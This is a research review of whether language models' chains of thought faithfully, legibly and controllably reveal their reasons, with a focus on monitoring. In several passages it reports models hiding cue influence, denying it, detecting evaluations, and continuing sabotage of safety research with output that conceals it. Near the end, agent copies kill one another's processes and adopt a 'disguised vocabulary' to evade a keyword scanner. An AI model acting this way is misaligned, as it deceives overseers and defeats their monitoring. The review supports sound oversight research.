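*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why working in steps helps. It treats a task as choosing one of N possible answers. If the model chooses directly, its expected error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe the prompt. If the model instead makes a series of smaller choices, the first among m₁ options, the second among m₂ and so on, the bound on its error is proportional to the sum m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …. With d = 2, N^(2/d) is 64 for a single choice among 64 answers, while the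 sum for three successive choices among four options is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

The number of possible answers can't be the only thing that determines whether reasoning in steps helps a model. Taken literally, the theory implies that a model gains nothing by reasoning in steps about whether someone was in the wrong, because with only two possible answers there is nothing to split up. But a yes-or-no question about a long calculation also has two answers, and it clearly needs working.

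Nadgir and colleagues limit their account to tasks such as logic, mathematics and code generation, where many possible prompts lead to a constrained set of valid answers. In creative writing, the range of acceptable answers may be as large as the range of prompts, and it is unclear whether the task has a tree of steps. The theory therefore gives no reason to think a model needs its written reasoning to produce a poem.

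### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can change one detail of a question and ask it again to look for hidden influences, even when they don't know the right answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social stereotypes.

In one question, a Black man and a white man are outside a shop at night. One is touching the window of a parked car and the other is texting, and the model has to pick which of them was trying to buy drugs. The story gives no real basis for an answer. When the Black man was touching the car, the model chose him and cited that behaviour. With the two descriptions swapped, it answered that it was unclear. If touching the car had been its real reason, it should have chosen the white man.

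In pairs where the answers did not follow the evidence in this way, an unbiased model would match the stereotype 50% of the time. Both models matched it modestly more often, and their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

The paper also tested 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which do have right answers. Cues such as a user's suggested answer lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

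*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without adding any cue. The researchers asked models plain comparison questions in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. For some pairs, models consistently answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but on 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. The researchers suspect that the models were inclined towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then justified that answer.

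The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging but may not carry over to advice. A model that recalls the sizes of X and Y can use them to correct its inclination toward one answer, whereas for a question about a missed wedding it can usually find reasonable arguments for either verdict.

### Moral choices in newer models

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models chose which of two groups of people to save, answered BBQ questions with the "unknown" option removed, and resolved everyday dilemmas. They made each choice with no cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a user's stated preference.

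The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while rerunning the questions without a cue shifted them by only 1 to 3 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek made a particular choice 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the direction of the cue.

Some cues backfired and made the model more likely to choose the other option. These backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the task about saving people and 10.5% on BBQ. For a sample of trials, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether it had. In 78% of the trials with significant backfires, the model identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. By contrast, in its few backfires on the task about saving people,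 DeepSeek said 92% of the time that the cue had affected its choice.

These denials are imperfect evidence of unfaithfulness. As in hint tests, the model would have made some of the same choices without the cue, so some of the denials could be true. The model also gave the denials in reply to a later question, so they don't show what its chain of thought would have disclosed.

Blandfort and colleagues found that models often explained a backfire in their chains of thought by openly objecting to discrimination. When the prompt contained three examples of earlier choices, reasoning more than tripled the examples' effect in both the task about saving people and BBQ. The chains of thought help explain this influence, since the models often wrote that the examples must reveal a hidden rule. In these cases, a reader could see how the prompt had influenced the choice.

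### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Xiong and colleagues tested for it with 200 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They applied three kinds of pressure in the prompts: presenting the story as the user's own, adding that the user thinks the author was not in the wrong, or adding that the user thinks the author was in the wrong. The monitor checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the pressure, for instance with a remark that the user seems to want agreement.

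The influence on the model's answer is hardest to disclose when the prompt presents the story as the user's own, because the prompt states no opinion for the model to mention. The model would have to recognise that it was being kinder to the user than to a stranger.

This test contributed nothing to the average gains Xiong and colleagues reported for each training set. They also did not run their draft-to-answer test on the stories, so it is unknown whether the verdicts depended on the written reasoning.

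*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports more reassuring results for models that handle images as well as text. It labels the reasoning and the answer separately as sycophantic or not. The rates of sycophancy in reasoning and in answers differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points after a single message and 0.77 points under repeated pressure. The most notable mismatch was in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 3.30% of cases, it reasoned sycophantically but still answered correctly. Under repeated pressure, that share fell to 0.84% as the answers became sycophantic too.

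A monitor could therefore usually predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be sycophantic. But the labels can match even when the reasoning doesn't reveal the real motive. A model might argue sincerely for the user's mistaken view without mentioning that the user holds it.

Comparisons with other kinds of task are scarce. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tests eight models and argues that some effects of social influence are specific to moral reasoning, but it compares 78 moral dilemmas with only 17 factual questions. The other moral tests described here also ask for a choice between two options. None of these tests changes the reasoning behind extended advice, a story or an essay to see whether the result changes.

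### Reasoning towards an existing belief

A model's reasoning may be slanted towards the answer it was already likely to give, even when that answer is not meant to please anyone. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studied this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities the model gave to each answer before reasoning, and treated lower entropy in those probabilities as a sign of stronger belief.

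When Mistral-7B, the model studied most closely, had a strong initial belief about a common-sense question, its reasoning was more likely to support that belief. That reasoning was also shorter, and gave more space to defending the chosen answer and less to rejecting the alternatives. If the same pattern holds for advice, one-sided reasoning would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that the question was easy.

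Wan and colleagues then gave each of two models reasoning written by the other. They used only questions where the reasoning contained enough information to reach an answer and that answer contradicted the receiving model's initial belief. The table shows how often the receiving model adopted the answer the reasoning supported.

| Questions | Model reading the reasoning | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
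|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Both models often kept their own answer when given adequate reasoning for another, especially when they had started out confident. They also followed the reasoning less often on questions about social situations. This is some of the more direct evidence that written reasoning has less influence on social judgements, although the models were reading someone else's reasoning and the questions had accepted answers.

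Wan and colleagues also propose that confirmation bias explains why reasoning improves accuracy less on subjective tasks. Mistral's results broadly fit this explanation. When it reasoned first, its accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on common-sense questions and rose by 12.6 points on algebra. But OLMo's accuracy rose by 14.3 points on the common-sense questions, which the researchers had ranked as the most prone to bias. They attribute the difference to Mistral's stronger initial beliefs. If they are right, a model's confidence before it reasons may matter more than how subjective the task is.

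Extending the experiment to open-ended advice would be difficult, because there is no fixed list of answers from which to calculate the initial belief.

### An emotional-support conversation

Anthropic describes a case from its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in which the model behaved well but its motives are unclear. In a simulated conversation covering many months, a user came to depend heavily on the model. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to turn to other people and a therapist.

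Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's internal activations into text. Several of the resulting descriptions referred to a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned graders or evaluation. One described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example", meaning text for an automated judge to score. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief discussion of whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.

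If the descriptions are right, the model correctly recognised that the situation was artificial, but for a long time its chain of thought did not include this. A reader would therefore have lacked important evidence about how the model would treat a real dependent user. The model might have encouraged the user to see a therapist out of concern for the user's welfare, because it expected a grader to approve, or for both reasons.

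### How the readout works

The tool is a natural language autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the difficulty is that nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly. The method instead tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

1. Record the model's activation, a long list of numbers, at one point in the text.
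2. Have one copy of the model describe that activation in words.
3. Have a second, shortened copy read only the description and try to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Train the first copy to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the second to reconstruct activations more accurately.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score the reconstruction by dividing its squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and their trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

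One of their experiments suggests that the descriptions can capture a hidden motive. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

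They also used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being evaluated. The tool detected such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being evaluated. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic tended to lower the detection rate.

### Why the readout is uncertain

The training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes accuracy rates of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about details.

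The same post tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was representing and the other from deliberately false ones. Their reconstruction scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, even though only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text were accurate, compared with 0.7% of the second's. One possible reason is that both usually quoted the last word correctly, which may provide much of the information needed. The model and training set were small, so Anthropic's larger autoencoders may be less prone to this.

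The readout from the emotional-support conversation concerns a broad theme that appeared at several points in the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues associate with greater accuracy. But they found it hard to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of the text. "Reward-model scoring example" might mean only that the conversation resembled training data, not that the model believed anyone was grading it.

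Even if the model believed this, the readout doesn't show that the belief affected its advice. Anthropic did not report changing the belief to see whether the advice changed. The activations also came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the example can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

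### Whether a model has a reason to leave its values out

Models might, however, express their values more freely in open-ended tasks, because they gain nothing by leaving those values out, whereas a model that cheats on a coding test has a reason not to mention it. If a model ranks honesty above loyalty, for example, writing out the argument may even improve its reply.

Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning does reveal their motives in such cases. The models that Blandfort and colleagues tested often stated their objections to discrimination. Mythos 5.1 also disclosed a less admirable motive. When given system prompts to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, it recognised in its chain of thought that the claim was false but complied, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

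But this applies mainly to values that a model would defend, and less to stereotypes or a wish to please the user. Judges are likely to mark down a reply that admits to these, and the model may not recognise their influence at all. Both kinds of motive appeared in the VPN example from Fu and colleagues' study, where the model objected to deceiving people but then chose the deceptive selling point. The stated principle made its reasoning more misleading, because a monitor that took it at face value would have predicted the opposite choice.

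## Whether readability and control over the text differ by task

A chain of thought can reveal a motive only if the monitor can follow the text and the model has not tailored it to hide something. Legibility concerns the first condition and controllability the second, and either could vary by task even if faithfulness did not. For example, legibility would differ if a model wrote plain English about a family quarrel but private shorthand about a card game, as it might.

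### How researchers score legibility

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito review several ways of scoring legibility. Emmons and colleagues had a language model rate the text on their 0-to-4 scale. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose also used a model as the judge, but had it look for meaningless text. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they could interpret the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's writing to reject bad responses.

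These methods can give different results for the same text. In the puzzle where a model starts with 17 and applies the same rule eight times to reach 57, a judge would probably find the chain of thought perfectly clear if it said only that eight applications of the rule give 57, but that wouldn't help a weak model check the result. A judge might rate a bare list of the eight intermediate numbers lower for being cryptic, even though the weak model could check each number in turn.

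A capable judge may also fill in missing steps without noticing, as Mittal and Arike's judges seem to have done. A rating from a strong model can therefore overstate how much a weaker monitor would understand, and developers often want to use weaker monitors because they are cheaper.

### Passing the reasoning to a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured legibility by how much the text helps a weak model. They collected 84,396 chains of thought that 12 open reasoning models produced on 5,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, 448 science questions from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They showed weak models increasingly long openings of each chain of thought, from the first 2% to the whole text, and recorded whether the models could finish the problem correctly. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with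 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Neither had reasoning training.

The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across the 50 cut-off points. If the weak model fails until it has seen 60% of the text and succeeds from then on, it is right at 21 of the 50 points, so the score is 0.42.

A second score measures how evenly the help is spread through the text. The score is −Σ h(x) log h(x), divided by log 50, where h(x) is the share of chains of thought on which the weak model first succeeds at point x. It is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if all 50 points are equally likely. The score exposes models whose reasoning seems helpful only because it reveals the answer at the start.

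GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, solving 81% of problems correctly, but it ranked 11th on the main score. Accuracy correlated negatively with the main score (−0.39). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions to the pattern, tying for third on accuracy but ranking first and third on the main score.

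Length explains more of the variation. Longer chains of thought helped the weak models more, with a correlation of 0.68. But length doesn't explain all of it, because the ranking changed only moderately when the researchers adjusted for length. The ranking also stayed much the same when they used only openings where the correct answer had not yet appeared.

Models that ranked high for legibility in one subject tended to rank high in the others. Legibility rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 between subjects, whereas accuracy rankings in mathematics and science had a correlation of only 0.52. This suggests that legibility is largely a trait of the model that carries over between subjects, as the training-data view would predict.

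The result is limited evidence about tasks. The models' rankings could match even if every model's reasoning were harder to use in science. The researchers also compared the models only on problems that all 12 had solved, which leaves out the hardest ones, where reasoning is likely to be longest and most tangled.

#### Checking the reasoning instead of continuing it

The subject mattered more when the weak models had to judge whether a chain of thought was correct. To create incorrect examples, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through the reasoning and carried it to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. The table shows how closely a model's main score tracked Phi-3-Mini's precision as a monitor, which is the share of the chains of thought it flagged that were wrong.

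| Questions | Correlation with precision | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Logic (LSAT) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In mathematics, more helpful reasoning was also associated with catching a larger share of the errors. In logic, it reduced false alarms but did not help the monitor find more errors. In science, no association remained after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that a weak model can check arithmetic or formal logic line by line, but can't check a claim about chemistry without knowing the chemistry.

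That explanation is plausible, though each correlation is based on at most a dozen models. The correlation in mathematics was also less robust for mistakes the models made themselves, falling from 0.87 to 0.48 after the adjustment for length. For those mistakes, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. Some of that gap may exist because the two models failed on different problems.

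Common grading models don't seem to encourage this kind of legibility. Roytburg and colleagues scored the chains of thought with two general reward models and one built for mathematics. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores barely correlated with how much the text helped a weak model.

### Denser reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

All 12 of those models were open, because developers of leading commercial models usually show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. Most of the evidence about commercial models comes from their developers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It contained more jargon and clipped phrasing, and in rare cases whole passages were almost illegible.

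This measurement comes from an automated audit in which two investigator models each put the model under test through about 1,450 scenarios, and Claude Mythos Preview scored every session on several dozen qualities. One was "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as text that is unlike human writing and difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on it than Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any rating by a model can be unreliable, and this judge was closely related to Mythos 5, so it may have found Mythos 5's shorthand easier to follow than a person would.

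The scenarios include conversations, coding sessions and work on a graphical desktop, but Anthropic gives only one average for illegible thinking across them. It reports misaligned behaviour separately for coding and graphical work, so it could presumably do the same for legibility. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios, which Anthropic chose to probe for bad behaviour, not to represent ordinary use.

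Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's training provides better evidence of a difference between tasks. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and researchers then read a selection. They found illegible reasoning in only a few training environments, during long episodes. The worst environment was a card puzzle, where most episodes with long reasoning near the end of training began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published example is a string of card symbols, arrows, capital letters, skull emojis and a German swear word, joined by hyphens.

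The legibility of the reasoning depends on its length as well as the task. Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. A monitor that sampled only the start of the reasoning, or only the text just before an action, could miss the illegible part.

Later models did not continue the trend. In Anthropic's September 2026 audit, which used about 2,100 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning was slightly less legible than Claude Opus 5's but more legible than that of Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 on most tests, so greater capability does not have to make reasoning harder to read. Sonnet 5's illegible reasoning was generally dense or repetitive, with an occasional word in the wrong language, according to a summary quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*.

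### Opaque or only specialised?

Some of this text may be like an expert's notes, hard to read only for people who don't know the subject. Parts of the card-puzzle passage look like an abbreviated record of a game, with numbered columns, spare cells and arrows for moves. A solitaire player could probably decode those parts, but others have no obvious meaning.

Anthropic describes the jargon as invented, which makes it harder to interpret than technical language. A reader can look up a chemist's term, but the only clue to a term the model coins during an episode is how the model uses it there, and it may mean something else in the next episode. Foreign words are a milder problem. While investigating apparent tampering with its experiment files, Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence, but a reader could understand it with a translation tool.

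The science results from Roytburg and colleagues look like a case of specialised text. The weak monitors did poorly on science questions generally, and more thorough reasoning did not help them. If the obstacle was missing knowledge, a monitor that knew more science would do better with the same text, though that knowledge would not help it read shorthand a model had made up.

Another result suggests that Mythos 5's dense style did not remove the main steps, at least in mathematics and physics. Anthropic took AIME mathematics problems and GPQA physics questions that have only a few known solutions, and checked how often a chain of thought that reached the right answer stated one of them. Mythos 5 did so about as often as other recent Claude models. But the judge was again a language model, and the questions were self-contained, whereas the illegible writing appeared in long episodes.

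Researchers could test this directly by giving the same passages to people who know the subject and people who don't. If only the experts can follow a passage, it is specialised. If neither group can, researchers could show them the earlier part of the transcript and see whether the shorthand has a consistent meaning. Researchers could also change one symbol and check whether the model's next move changes. If it does, the model is using the text as working memory even though nobody can read it.

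### How often models follow instructions about their reasoning

The clearest published figures on controllability come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. It asked Claude models to follow constraints on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, while answering questions. Claude Mythos Preview complied 78% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos 5 and 30% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests gave broadly similar results, with Mythos 5 about as controllable as Mythos Preview and more so than Opus 4.8.

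Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, which it sometimes surpassed. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. That assessment seems right, because the test measures whether a model can shape its reasoning when asked, which provides little evidence of whether it would do so unasked. The measured rates of control also vary greatly with the wording of the request, so a low rate may underestimate what a model can do.

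OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can also control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that the rate of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. These rates should not be ranked against the Claude figures because the questions and wording may have differed.

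#### The missing tasks

The Claude tests used three question-and-answer sets: GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many disciplines at expert level. Anthropic and the institute each combine the results from all three into a single rate for each model. Anthropic's system cards give no rate for coding, computer use or open-ended advice, and no separate rate for mathematics, so the published figures can't show whether controllability differs between these domains.

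Results from exam questions could overstate a model's control in long tasks. Suppose a model keeps a forbidden word out of its reasoning on 95% of exam questions. If it did equally well on each piece of reasoning in a longer task, and lapses were independent, it would avoid the word throughout a session with 50 pieces only about 8% of the time. In practice lapses may cluster, which would make the drop smaller.

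A model may also be able to leave out an arbitrary word more easily than a plan it is carrying out. In one test with agents, Mythos 5 was told not to mention a covert side task but mentioned it in nearly every run. This fits the argument from necessity.

The same argument suggests that control would matter most on tasks that need little reasoning, where a model can simply leave things out. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of it evading monitors may mostly be limited to such tasks. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 could often complete both its assigned work and a harmful side task without written reasoning, although its harmful actions then tended to be less subtle. If this is right, computer use could include both extremes, because a single click may need no written reasoning while a plan with many steps may need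 a lot.

Models can also try to control their text without being asked. In one case Anthropic describes, several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems were accidentally given the same workspace and began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic found only one such incident, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. But it happened during agent work, which the controllability tests don't cover, and it shows how an attempt at control could make reasoning less legible.

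### Why the properties can move apart

The Claude results show that legibility and controllability can change independently. Of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Mythos Preview had the most control over its reasoning and Mythos 5 wrote the least legibly. Mythos 5.1 had more control than Mythos 5 and also wrote more legibly. A monitor could therefore read its reasoning more easily, but would have slightly more reason to question whether the model had shaped the text.

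Neither readability nor the model's control over the text is enough to establish whether the text is faithful. The schoolbook derivation of 36 + 59 was easy to read but unfaithful, while the card-puzzle shorthand could be a faithful record of the moves the model was considering and still be useless to a monitor. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request may still omit a hint because it never represented the hint as worth mentioning, and a model with excellent control over its reasoning text may have no reason to use that control.

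Training can also change one property without the others. A length penalty can make the writing more clipped without rewarding concealment. A grader that marks down admissions could reduce faithfulness without making the prose less clear.

Anthropic's audit scored Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 about equally on "unfaithful thinking", although Mythos 5 was less legible than the other two. But this score measures something narrower than faithfulness. It is high when the reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only the model's reply, so it compares the reasoning with the reply and doesn't test what produced either.

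When a model's reasoning and output disagree, the reasoning may be more accurate than the output. The UK institute started models partway through simulated research projects in which the earlier steps, written by the testers, had already undermined safety work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When the earlier steps included reasoning and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos 5's reasoning and output disagreed 69% of the time. Opus 4.8's never did, but it continued so rarely that this figure rests on few cases. The institute treats these mismatches as covert behaviour. If the output concealed the sabotage, a monitor would have had better evidence from the chain of thought, even though a high score for "unfaithful thinking" would have suggested that the reasoning was unreliable.
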